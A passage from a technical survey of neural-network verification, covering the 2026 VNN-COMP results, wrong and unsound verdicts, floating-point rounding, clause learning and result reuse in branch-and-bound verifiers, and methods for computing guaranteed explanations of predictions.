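One benchmark in the 2026 competition makes verification harder by changing only the phases. Its generator, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more neurons of undecided phase. For example, if a neuron is always active and its value z lies between 1 and 3, then

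z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

so two undecided neurons can replace it. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 queries, PyRAT 94 and a newer verifier called Bright 82.

Interval training computes interval bounds on a small region around each training example and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong answer. This favours functions for which interval bounds are accurate. For example, the function x1 has the same values as f at the corners of the square, but its interval bound is exactly 1, while the bound for f is 2.

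The price is usually accuracy. For a set of difficult benchmark queries, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers with a method that uses interval bounds, and Ladner and colleagues report the results. The first section mentioned their timeouts. Four of the networks classify the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and each was trained for a particular perturbation size ε:

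| Network | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the network gives the correct answer throughout the region. The regions in the last two rows are four times as wide in every direction, but the verifier timed out less often. A likely reason is that training for larger regions leaves fewer neurons undecided, though it also lowers accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

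The first two rows also show how timeouts can distort a comparison. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's, but its timeout rate is almost 8 points higher, so it may be just as robust and only harder to verify.

### The 2026 competition

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries about 467 networks, and an optional extended track had another 245 queries. All 13 tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, for a maximum of 2,400 in the regular track. These are the results of seven of the tools in that track:

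| Place | Tool | Score | Queries settled | Share | Wrong or unsupported verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

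Not every tool attempted every benchmark, so a low share of settled queries can reflect missing features as well as slow search. α,β-CROWN left 208 queries (6.2 per cent) without a verdict because of timeouts, errors or inconclusive results. But it settled every query in one easy set of small sentence classifiers, which accounts for almost a third of the total. Without that set, it settled 90.9 per cent of queries.

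SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows how much of the competition can be solved without search. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation once, with optimised slopes and without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27 per cent as many. The additional techniques in the leading tools therefore help mostly with proofs.

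Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months by combining methods from earlier verifiers. Vibecheck finished close behind the winner and gave no wrong verdicts.

The benchmarks differ widely in size and difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
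| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Binarized traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

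A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard its queries are to settle. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer, but some of its queries change only one pixel. On the traffic sign networks, the tools found a counterexample for every query they settled and proved no properties.

Verifying the ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

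Progress since the previous year is harder to measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, settling 2,575 queries to NeuralSAT's 2,437. The regular track had 16 benchmarks that year, so the higher total in 2026 partly reflects a larger competition. In both years, the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The organisers want to add benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year.

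### Wrong verdicts

A counterexample is easy to check, but the competition doesn't require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds. It accepts that verdict unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the count of wrong verdicts can miss incorrect claims that a property holds.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle, and took first place. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A tool that reported "holds" for every property without checking any could have earned the same score, so the score does not show whether ACT's result is a real advance. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong verdicts.

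Even obvious errors don't always mean a tool's method is unsound. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 verdicts marked wrong, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the sentence classifiers. The penalties reduced its score there from about 89 to 0, and without them it would have finished third.

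SoundnessBench is designed to catch false proofs using deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong verdict came on this benchmark, as did NeuralSAT's other eight wrong verdicts.

Another benchmark, described in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), uses logical formulas with known answers. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false. For example, "y1 or not y2" becomes ReLU(y2 − y1), which is 1 only when y1 = 0 and y2 = 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

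Fractional inputs would break this, because setting every variable to 0.5 makes all clause neurons zero whenever each clause has at least two different variables, whether or not the formula has a solution. To exclude fractions, a second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables and is required to be at most 0. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so only inputs of 0 and 1 meet this requirement. Manino and colleagues also found that an earlier published condition meant to exclude fractions accepts every value between 0 and 1.

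To make a formula with a solution, they choose an assignment first and add only clauses that it satisfies. To make a formula without a solution, they start from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replace a clause c with the two clauses "c or y" and "c or not y", which together mean the same as c. The competition's version has 50 formulas of each kind. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, gave all 100 correct answers. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 properties. SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

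### Real numbers and rounded ones

An exact bound is normally exact for a network that computes with real numbers, but both the verifier and the deployed network usually round. The first section described networks built to exploit that difference. Rounding does not invalidate a proof if the margin between the bound and the limit being proved is larger than the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in the running example is less than a millionth, so the bound of 1 still proves that f never exceeds 1.5. Deep networks can amplify rounding errors, so they may need a much larger margin.

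Close to the threshold, even checking a counterexample becomes difficult. In 2025, organisers found cases where the same input violated a property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance and then allowing an error of one millionth when checking a counterexample. The number of wrong verdicts changed as follows:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
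|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

A tolerance can also make two contradictory answers count as correct. The running example never exceeds 1 on the unit square, but with an input tolerance of one millionth, x1 = 1.000001 and x2 = 0.5 would count as a counterexample to this bound, because f is 1.000002 there. In 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to lie in the stated region without any tolerance, and kept only the limited output tolerance described in the first section. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise, since the software that checks counterexamples also rounds.

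Some verifiers account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. By contrast, NNV and n2v, two tools from the same university, include a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a "holds" verdict from that method is not exact even in real arithmetic.

The strictest approach is to verify the program that will actually run. Manino and colleagues show why this can matter with SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. They tested 58 properties of standard mathematical functions and 57 of activation functions on every possible 32-bit input, and 29 of the 115 failed.

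One benchmark contains 912 small verification problems written in C, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Eight general software verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Replacing the standard mathematical functions with explicit code made little difference.

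The same study offers some reassurance about ordinary verifiers. When 208 competition queries with counterexamples were translated into C, the violation could be reproduced for all but two. This test doesn't measure how often a proof for real numbers fails in the C version, because that would require a verifier that works on the C code.

### The distance to language models

Of the networks in the competition, the vision transformers are the most similar to current language models, since both use the transformer design. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN settled only 62 per cent of the queries on them, even though the queries allow each colour value of a small image to change by at most 1/255.

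LLaMA-7B, the language model in the earlier experiments on most probable outputs, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the largest of these transformers and about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, an open language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 13 million times as many as the largest transformer.

Faster computers alone would not close this gap. A transformer multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and it uses exponential functions to weight the parts of the input. Fixing the phase of every ReLU therefore doesn't make the transformer linear, and a linear program can't solve the remaining cases exactly. A verifier can divide the ranges of these functions into smaller pieces and bound each one, but as with the strips of the unit square, the bounds may approach the true maximum without reaching it.

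## Reusing results within and between searches

A branch-and-bound verifier can prove nearly the same thing thousands of times in different parts of its search tree. AND/OR search avoids such repetition in graphical models by storing the answers to independent subproblems, but ordinary networks rarely split into such subproblems. A verifier can instead store any combination of phase decisions that it has shown to leave no possible counterexample, and skip every other branch that contains that combination.

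### A clause from a failed branch

The two-input network computes f = a1 + a2, where a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). On the unit square, a1 and a2 are each at most 1. Suppose we ask whether f ever reaches 1.2 on this square. Its maximum is 1, so the answer is no, but the triangle relaxation gives a first upper bound of 1.5, so the verifier has to split.

If the search assumes that the first neuron is active and the second inactive, a2 is 0 and f is at most 1, so the branch fails. This failure doesn't depend on the first decision, because a1 is at most 1 in either phase. Every case with the second neuron inactive therefore fails, so the verifier can record the conflict clause "the second neuron is active", which is shorter than a clause ruling out only this pair of decisions. It has a single literal, which is a statement about the phase of one neuron. In a longer clause, at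 least one literal must be true.

The clause describes counterexamples, not all inputs. The second neuron is inactive at (0, 1), for example, but f is 0 there.

In the same way, the case with the first neuron inactive gives the clause "the first neuron is active". If both neurons are active, f = 2x1 − 1 is at most 1, which gives the clause "the first neuron is inactive or the second is inactive". The three clauses cannot all hold, so no input reaches 1.2.

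Short clauses are much more useful than long ones. A clause that lists every decision on the failed branch prunes nothing in the rest of the same search tree, because every other branch differs in at least one decision. A clause with k literals excludes one in 2ᵏ phase combinations, so a clause with one literal excludes half of them and a clause with 20 excludes fewer than one in a million.

The clause "the second neuron is active" stays valid on any smaller region within the unit square, because every input there was already covered. It also stays valid for a higher threshold, such as f ≥ 1.3. It fails for f ≥ 0.9, since the second neuron is inactive at (0.96, 0.98), where f = 0.94. It can also fail on a larger region. If the inputs can go up to 1.2, the second neuron is inactive at (1.15, 1.2), where f = 1.35.

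### Tracing a proof back to its decisions

In a large network, it is hard to tell which of many decisions made a branch fail. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that finds these decisions by analysing the proof of failure. It combines a SAT solver, which chooses phases and stores clauses, with the older verifier Marabou, which handles the linear constraints.

When a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. In the example, combining f = a1 + a2 with f ≥ 1.2, a1 ≤ 1 and a2 ≤ 0 gives 1.2 ≤ 1. PICID checks where each bound in this sum came from:

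- A bound from the original query, such as a1 ≤ 1, adds nothing to the clause.
- A bound from a decision, such as a2 ≤ 0, adds the opposite of that decision.
- If the program derived the bound earlier in the search, PICID analyses that derivation in the same way and adds the literals it finds.

The program's derived bounds are called lemmas. Before tracing them back, the program discards those the proof doesn't need. Several proofs can use the same lemma, so PICID caches each lemma's clause the first time it analyses that lemma. Each lemma depends only on earlier ones, so the tracing always ends.

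Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The time limit was 30 or 90 minutes per query, depending on the benchmark. The times below are averages over queries without a counterexample that all the compared configurations settled:

| Benchmark | Queries | Settled by Marabou | Settled by PICID | Time, Marabou | Time, PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
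| ACAS Xu | 180 | 122 | 137 | 522 s | 226 s |
| Controller certificates | 20 | 17 | 18 | 174 s | 64 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 780 | 866 | 94 s | 19 s |
| Digit classifiers | 540 | 201 | 234 | 343 s | 75 s |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on these queries. Splitting each query among parallel workers on 16 cores raised the speedup to between 4 and 10.2 times, so the extra cores only about halved the time. The workers don't yet share clauses.

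For queries with a counterexample, speedups ranged from 0.66 (a slowdown) to 2.9. On the digit classifiers, PICID found 25 counterexamples, compared with 36 for Marabou. A search for a counterexample can stop at the first one, so trying the right branch early may matter more than ruling out the others.

These figures don't isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also changes how the search chooses its next decision. Faster bounding methods can matter more than clause learning. NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses, settled all 180 ACAS Xu queries and averaged 49 seconds on the shared queries without a counterexample. PICID leaves out some of NeuralSAT's methods because they are hard to prove in detail.

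Clause learning also makes rounding errors more dangerous, because a wrong clause can make the rest of the search miss a real counterexample. An independent checker therefore examines PICID's proofs. More than 99 per cent were valid, and the checker rejected two. In another case, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, but its proof had marked gaps where the error could have occurred.

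### Passing clauses to the next query

Users often ask a series of similar queries about one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou so that it can reuse clauses from earlier queries in later ones. The new query must refine the old one, meaning that both concern the same network and that the new input region and the new set of unwanted outputs each lie within the corresponding old one.

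To prove soundness, suppose the old query ruled out a combination of phases, but the new query had a counterexample with that combination. That counterexample would also lie in the old region and give an output in the old set. The network is the same, so its neurons would have the same phases, and the old query could not have ruled out the combination.

Inheritance helps only if the old query timed out or found a counterexample. If it proved that none exists, the refined query has none either and needs no search. Suppose instead that a verifier times out on f ≥ 1.2 after deriving that the second neuron must be active. If it then cuts the unit square in half and searches each half separately, both searches can start with that neuron's phase fixed.

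A SAT solver runs beside the main search and stores the clauses. At each node, the verifier computes numerical bounds, then gives the SAT solver all the phases fixed so far. If they contradict the clauses, the verifier discards the node. The clauses can also force a phase. For example, if a clause requires neuron 4 or neuron 9 to be active, and the search has made neuron 4 inactive, neuron 9 must be active. The verifier adds this as a new linear constraint, which can tighten its bounds.

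Elsaleh and colleagues tested three tasks:

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Speedup | Clauses recorded | Nodes discarded or phases forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | – | – | none reported | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The first task was to find, to within 0.001, how far each of 1,000 digit images can change before the prediction might change. A binary search tries different radii, and queries with smaller radii reuse clauses from queries with larger ones. With this reuse, the number of images finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

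The second task came from training a safety certificate for a controller that docks a spacecraft. Each query started with a five-second limit. If it timed out, the verifier split the input region in half and allowed each half 1.5 times as long. The comparison covers the 491 queries that needed at least one split and excludes the 189 that needed none. With reuse, the verifier settled all 491, two more than without it.

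For the third task, the program looked for minimal sufficient reasons for the classification of traffic signs. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced clauses that the program could reuse in a later query. For those 70, the average size of the reason fell from 848.5 features to 844.2. Recording clauses sometimes slowed the program slightly for about the first 20 seconds, but after that it also found smaller reasons sooner.

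The recorded clauses rarely had any effect, perhaps because many were too long. Unlike PICID, this system doesn't try to remove unnecessary decisions from its clauses. Shorter clauses would apply more often and remain valid under the same condition, but Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening them for future work.

### Turning clauses into cuts

A clause in a SAT solver has no effect until the search has made all but one of its literals false. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn clauses into linear constraints, which take effect earlier. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN.

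In the mixed-integer encoding, the variable δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the clause "neuron 4 or neuron 9 is active" becomes the cut δ4 + δ9 ≥ 1. The relaxation allows fractional values of δ, so this cut can tighten bounds even on branches where neither neuron's phase is decided.

In the running example, suppose one search tree first splits on the first neuron and another on the second. In both trees, f ≥ 1.2 is impossible when that neuron is inactive, which gives the cuts δ1 ≥ 1 and δ2 ≥ 1. Either cut alone leaves the bound at 1.5, but together they force both neurons to be active and lower the bound to 1, so neither tree needs another split. Unlike the cut a1 + a2 ≤ x1 in the previous section, these cuts exclude real inputs, such as (0, 0). They are safe because f is below 1.2 at every excluded input.

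To shorten a clause, BICCOS drops the decisions that improved the bound least and recomputes the bound. If the branch still fails, the remaining decisions give a stronger cut, and BICCOS repeats the process. It also explores branches near the root first, because they contain fewer decisions.

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with two other methods from the same toolkit, one without cuts and one with cuts from a general integer-programming solver. The table shows how many properties each proved:

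| Benchmark | No cuts | Cuts from a general solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 image classifiers | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet classifiers, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the last two benchmarks, where the general solver was too slow to provide useful cuts, BICCOS gained five or six proofs each. Its largest gain over the general solver's cuts was on an older CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images verified rose from 49 to 54.5 per cent.

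BICCOS can also build several search trees at the start and share cuts between them, as in the example above. Adding this to the basic version increased the share of verified properties on two of ten benchmarks, by half a percentage point each, and reduced it on four. These results don't support the paper's claim that it significantly improves performance.

### Restarting from an earlier tree

A verifier can also store the leaves of a finished search tree and use them as the starting cases for the next query. For f ≥ 1.2, a search that splits on the second neuron first has three leaves: the second neuron inactive; the second active and the first inactive; and both active. These cases cover every input, so any other query on the network can start from them. The verifier must compute a new bound for each leaf, because the old result may no longer hold.

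If the next query needs the same tree, starting from the old leaves avoids just under half of the bound computations, because a tree with n leaves has n − 1 inner nodes. If every node takes equally long, this makes the search at most about twice as fast. If the next query needs fewer splits, starting from the old leaves can slow the search down. For example, the triangle relaxation can show in one step that f never reaches 1.6, but restarting from the three leaves would take three steps.

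In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured how leaf reuse affects the series of queries used to compute an explanation. On networks with 100 ReLU neurons, it made the program 1.7 to 1.8 times faster, cutting the average time from 477 to 275 seconds on traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds on CIFAR-10. On networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, it made almost no difference. They suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

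They saved more time on the small networks by reusing a single point. When a query allows one more feature to change, their attack starts from the point closest to a counterexample in the previous query and changes only the new feature. This reduced the average times further, to 55 and 25 seconds. The reused point does not have to be proved correct, because the program checks any counterexample by running the network.

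*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses a search tree after the network's weights change. The updated network must have the same architecture so that the old splits still apply. The new search starts from a modified version of the old tree and gives priority to splits that worked well in the earlier proof. Conflict clauses, however, can become invalid when the weights change. For example, if we multiply the output of the running example by 1.3, the input (0.96, 0.98) gives about 1.22 with the second neuron inactive, so the clause for f ≥ 1.2 no longer holds.

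A verifier can also reuse a proof about the later layers. In the running example, the prediction is negative whenever a1 and a2 are both at most 0.2, because their sum is then below 0.5. For x1 between 0.2 and 0.4 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.6, a1 is 0 and a2 is at most 0.1, so the stored result applies. In a deep network, a match like this lets the verifier skip all the later layers. Unlike ordinary caching, it doesn't require two inputs to produce exactly the same activation vector. FANC, which Elsaleh and colleagues mention, transfers bounds between a network and approximate versions of it, but the program has to check that the bounds still hold after the change.

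These methods differ in what they store and when it remains valid:

| Stored result | Valid for a new query if | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict clause | The new query refines the old one | Branches with the same failed combination |
| Learned cut | The new query refines the old one | Splits, through tighter bounds |
| Leaves of a search tree | The network has the same neurons | Bound computations at inner nodes |
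| Safe set of hidden values | The later layers and the property are the same, and the new values lie in the set | Work on the later layers |

### Why the savings are smaller than with context caching

The average speedups here are constant factors, mostly below five, while context caching can reduce an exponential search to a linear one. In a chain of binary variables, for example, two stored answers per position cover every assignment to the earlier variables. A conflict clause covers only branches that contain its combination of phases. Each neuron in a dense network depends on many inputs, so a proof of failure may need many decisions, which can make the clause long.

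Clauses may not recover the saving even when a network has independent parts. Suppose we add the outputs of ten copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and ask whether the total reaches 12. The true maximum is 10. With the triangle relaxation, each copy contributes 1.5 to the bound at first. Once the search has fixed enough phases in a copy, that copy contributes 1, or 0 if both of its neurons are inactive.

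Each copy has three phase combinations in which at least one of its neurons is active. The bound falls below 12 only after the search has settled at least seven copies, since 7 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 11.5. A clause from a failed branch therefore excludes at most one in 3⁷ = 2,187 of the ways to choose one of these combinations for every copy. The search needs at least 2,187 failed branches, however well it shortens its clauses, and this number grows exponentially with the number of copies. A program that maximises each copy separately examines only three cases per copy, or 30 in total.

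Clause learning saves an exponential amount of work on some logical formulas, and ReLU networks can encode formulas, so this example doesn't rule out such savings on other networks. The example's result also depends on the relaxation. Adding the cut a1 + a2 ≤ x1 to each copy lowers the first bound to 10, which answers the query without any splits.

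## Computing guaranteed explanations of single predictions

A verifier can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason with one query. It fixes the features in the set, lets the others vary, and looks for an input with a different prediction. Finding a small sufficient set takes a series of these checks, and most of the work on guaranteed explanations aims to reduce the number of checks or the computation each one requires.

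### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at the value it has in the input.
2. Pick a feature and let it vary, along with any features that are already free.
3. Ask a verifier whether the prediction can now change. If it can't, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once for each remaining feature. The features that are still fixed at the end form the reason.

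The two-input network gives f = 1 at (1, 1), so the prediction is positive. Suppose both inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. If the program frees x1 first, f equals x1 and falls to 0 at x1 = 0, so x1 has to stay fixed. Freeing x2 while x1 = 1 leaves f at 1, so the explanation is {x1}.

One pass is enough because freeing more features never removes a counterexample. If freeing a feature let the prediction change early in the run, it would still do so at the end. With a complete verifier, the result is therefore minimal, and n features take n queries. If the verifier's bounds are loose, the algorithm may fix a feature again only because the verifier failed to prove that the prediction could not change. The final set is then still sufficient but may not be minimal.

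The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to free features. Suppose each input can move by at most 0.3 from (1, 1). Freeing only x1 lowers f to 0.7 at worst, and freeing only x2 leaves it at 1. But with both free, f(0.7, 0.7) = 0.4, and the prediction changes. The algorithm frees whichever feature it tries first and keeps the other, so it returns {x2} if it starts with x1 and {x1} if it starts with x2.

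The order in which features are freed can also affect the size of the reason. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant owns a house, or has both a job and no debts. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, a program that frees the house first ends with {job, no debts}. If it frees the job first, it can also free the debts and ends with {house}. Both reasons are minimal, but only {house} is smallest.

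### From contrastive sets to the smallest reason

The loan applicant has two minimal contrastive sets, {house, job} and {house, no debts}, because changing both features in either set alters the prediction. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each contrastive set. If it contained none from one of them, all the features in that set would be free to change, and the prediction could change too.

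A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), building on earlier work by Reiter, states that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. In the loan example these are {house} and {job, no debts}. A smallest hitting set is therefore a smallest sufficient reason.

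A program can often find a smallest sufficient reason without listing every contrastive set. It keeps a list of the contrastive sets found so far, computes a smallest hitting set of the list, and uses the verifier to check whether this hitting set is sufficient. If it is, no smaller reason exists, because every sufficient reason must hit all the sets on the list. If it isn't, the verifier returns a counterexample, and the features in which it differs from the input form a new contrastive set.

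For the loan applicant, a run could go like this:

| Smallest hitting set tried | Counterexample | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| {} | no house, no job, debts | {house, job, no debts} |
| {job} | no house, job, debts | {house, no debts} |
| {no debts} | no house, no job, no debts | {house, job} |
| {house} | none | – |

Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this is often faster than searching for a smallest reason directly. The list of sets to hit can still grow exponentially.

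*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all the minimal contrastive sets for a decision tree in polynomial time, so only the hitting-set step remains hard. Each leaf with the opposite prediction gives one set, containing the features that would have to change for the input to reach that leaf. The program then discards any set that contains another.

### Three kinds of model

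The first section gave the results of Barceló and colleagues for checking a reason and for finding a smallest one. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason with one check for each of the n features. For free decision diagrams and perceptrons, each check takes polynomial time, so finding a minimal reason does too. For ReLU networks, each of the n checks is a coNP-complete problem. Finding a smallest reason is NP-complete even for free decision diagrams.

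Perceptrons allow a smallest reason in polynomial time because each feature has its own separate effect on the sum. Take a perceptron that is positive if

5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4 ≥ 6.

At (1, 1, 1, 1) the sum is 11, so it can fall by 5 without changing the prediction. Freeing a feature can lower the sum by as much as its weight. If the program frees the features with the smallest weights first, it frees x4 and x3, which can lower the sum by 3 in total. Freeing x2 as well could lower it by 6, so the smallest reason is therefore {x1, x2}. If the program frees x1 first, the sum can already fall by 5, so it can't free any other feature and ends with {x2, x3, x4}.

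Counting positive inputs remains hard for perceptrons in general. In this small example, fixing x1 = 1 leaves eight completions (ways to fill in the other features). Seven of them are positive, so {x1} is close to being a sufficient reason but is not one.

### Additive networks

A neural additive model keeps the separate effects of a perceptron but replaces each weight with a small network:

f(x) = β + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn).

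Freeing a feature lets its small network shift the total towards the other class by up to some maximum amount. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives an algorithm that sorts the features by this maximum and frees as many as possible, starting with the smallest.

The features can be sorted without computing their exact costs. For each small network, a verifier repeatedly halves the interval that contains the cost until the intervals of different features no longer overlap. These searches can run in parallel. Once the features are in order, a binary search finds how many the program can free, which takes about ten queries to the whole model for 1,000 features. The deletion algorithm would take 1,000 queries and guarantee only a minimal reason. For a general network, finding a smallest reason can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. Separating two almost equal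 costs takes more steps, but for ReLU networks the total number of queries is still at most linear in the size of the model's description.

The experiments compared this algorithm with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets. The deletion algorithm used either a fixed order or an order that starts with the features to which the output is least sensitive:

| Dataset | Additive algorithm | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
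|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The sensitivity order gave reasons close to the smallest size on CREDIT but hardly helped on Breast Cancer, so it is not a reliable substitute for finding a smallest reason. The additive algorithm was not always faster than deletion in the fixed order. On FICO HELOC, it took more than twice as long.

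A version that replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31 per cent of its reasons on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC. Many of these reasons were too small because the samples had missed a narrow peak or dip in one of the functions.

### Explanations for image classifiers

Most image classifiers are not additive, so explaining their predictions still requires checks on the whole network. Early programs used general solvers. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, ran the deletion algorithm with a mixed-integer solver on networks with two layers and tens of neurons. An encoding with fewer variables reduced the total time by up to 16 per cent because the constraints took less time to build. The time for computing the explanations hardly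 changed.

*VeriX* (2022) ran the deletion algorithm with a neural network verifier and let the value of each free pixel change only slightly. It showed that the order in which pixels are tried strongly affects the size of the reason and the running time. Its successor VeriX+, presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free a group of pixels with one query and splits the group if the query fails. This gives the same result as freeing the pixels one by one, usually with fewer queries.

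Running the checks on a smaller network also saves time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) remove groups of neurons that behave similarly and add the range of their possible contributions to the next layer. The smaller network outputs a range that always includes the original network's output. Any set of features that guarantees the prediction on the smaller network therefore also guarantees it on the original.

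Suppose the program fixes x1 at 1 in the two-input network and lets x2 vary between 0.7 and 1. The second neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.3. If the program replaces the neuron with this range, f is still at least 0.7, so x2 can stay free. If x2 can instead vary between 0 and 1, the neuron's range also grows to between 0 and 1, and the smaller network's lower bound at x2 = 0 is 0. But the original network gives f(1, 0) = 1, so this is not a real counterexample, and the program has to restore the neuron and check again.

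On larger networks, the method starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds another 10 per cent each time it meets such a false counterexample. Bassan and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and on two convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and traffic signs. Each pixel could move by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the average time to finish, and the average size of the reason when both methods had to stop at a time limit:

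| Images | Pixels | Full network | Smaller networks | Time limit | Size, full network | Size, smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

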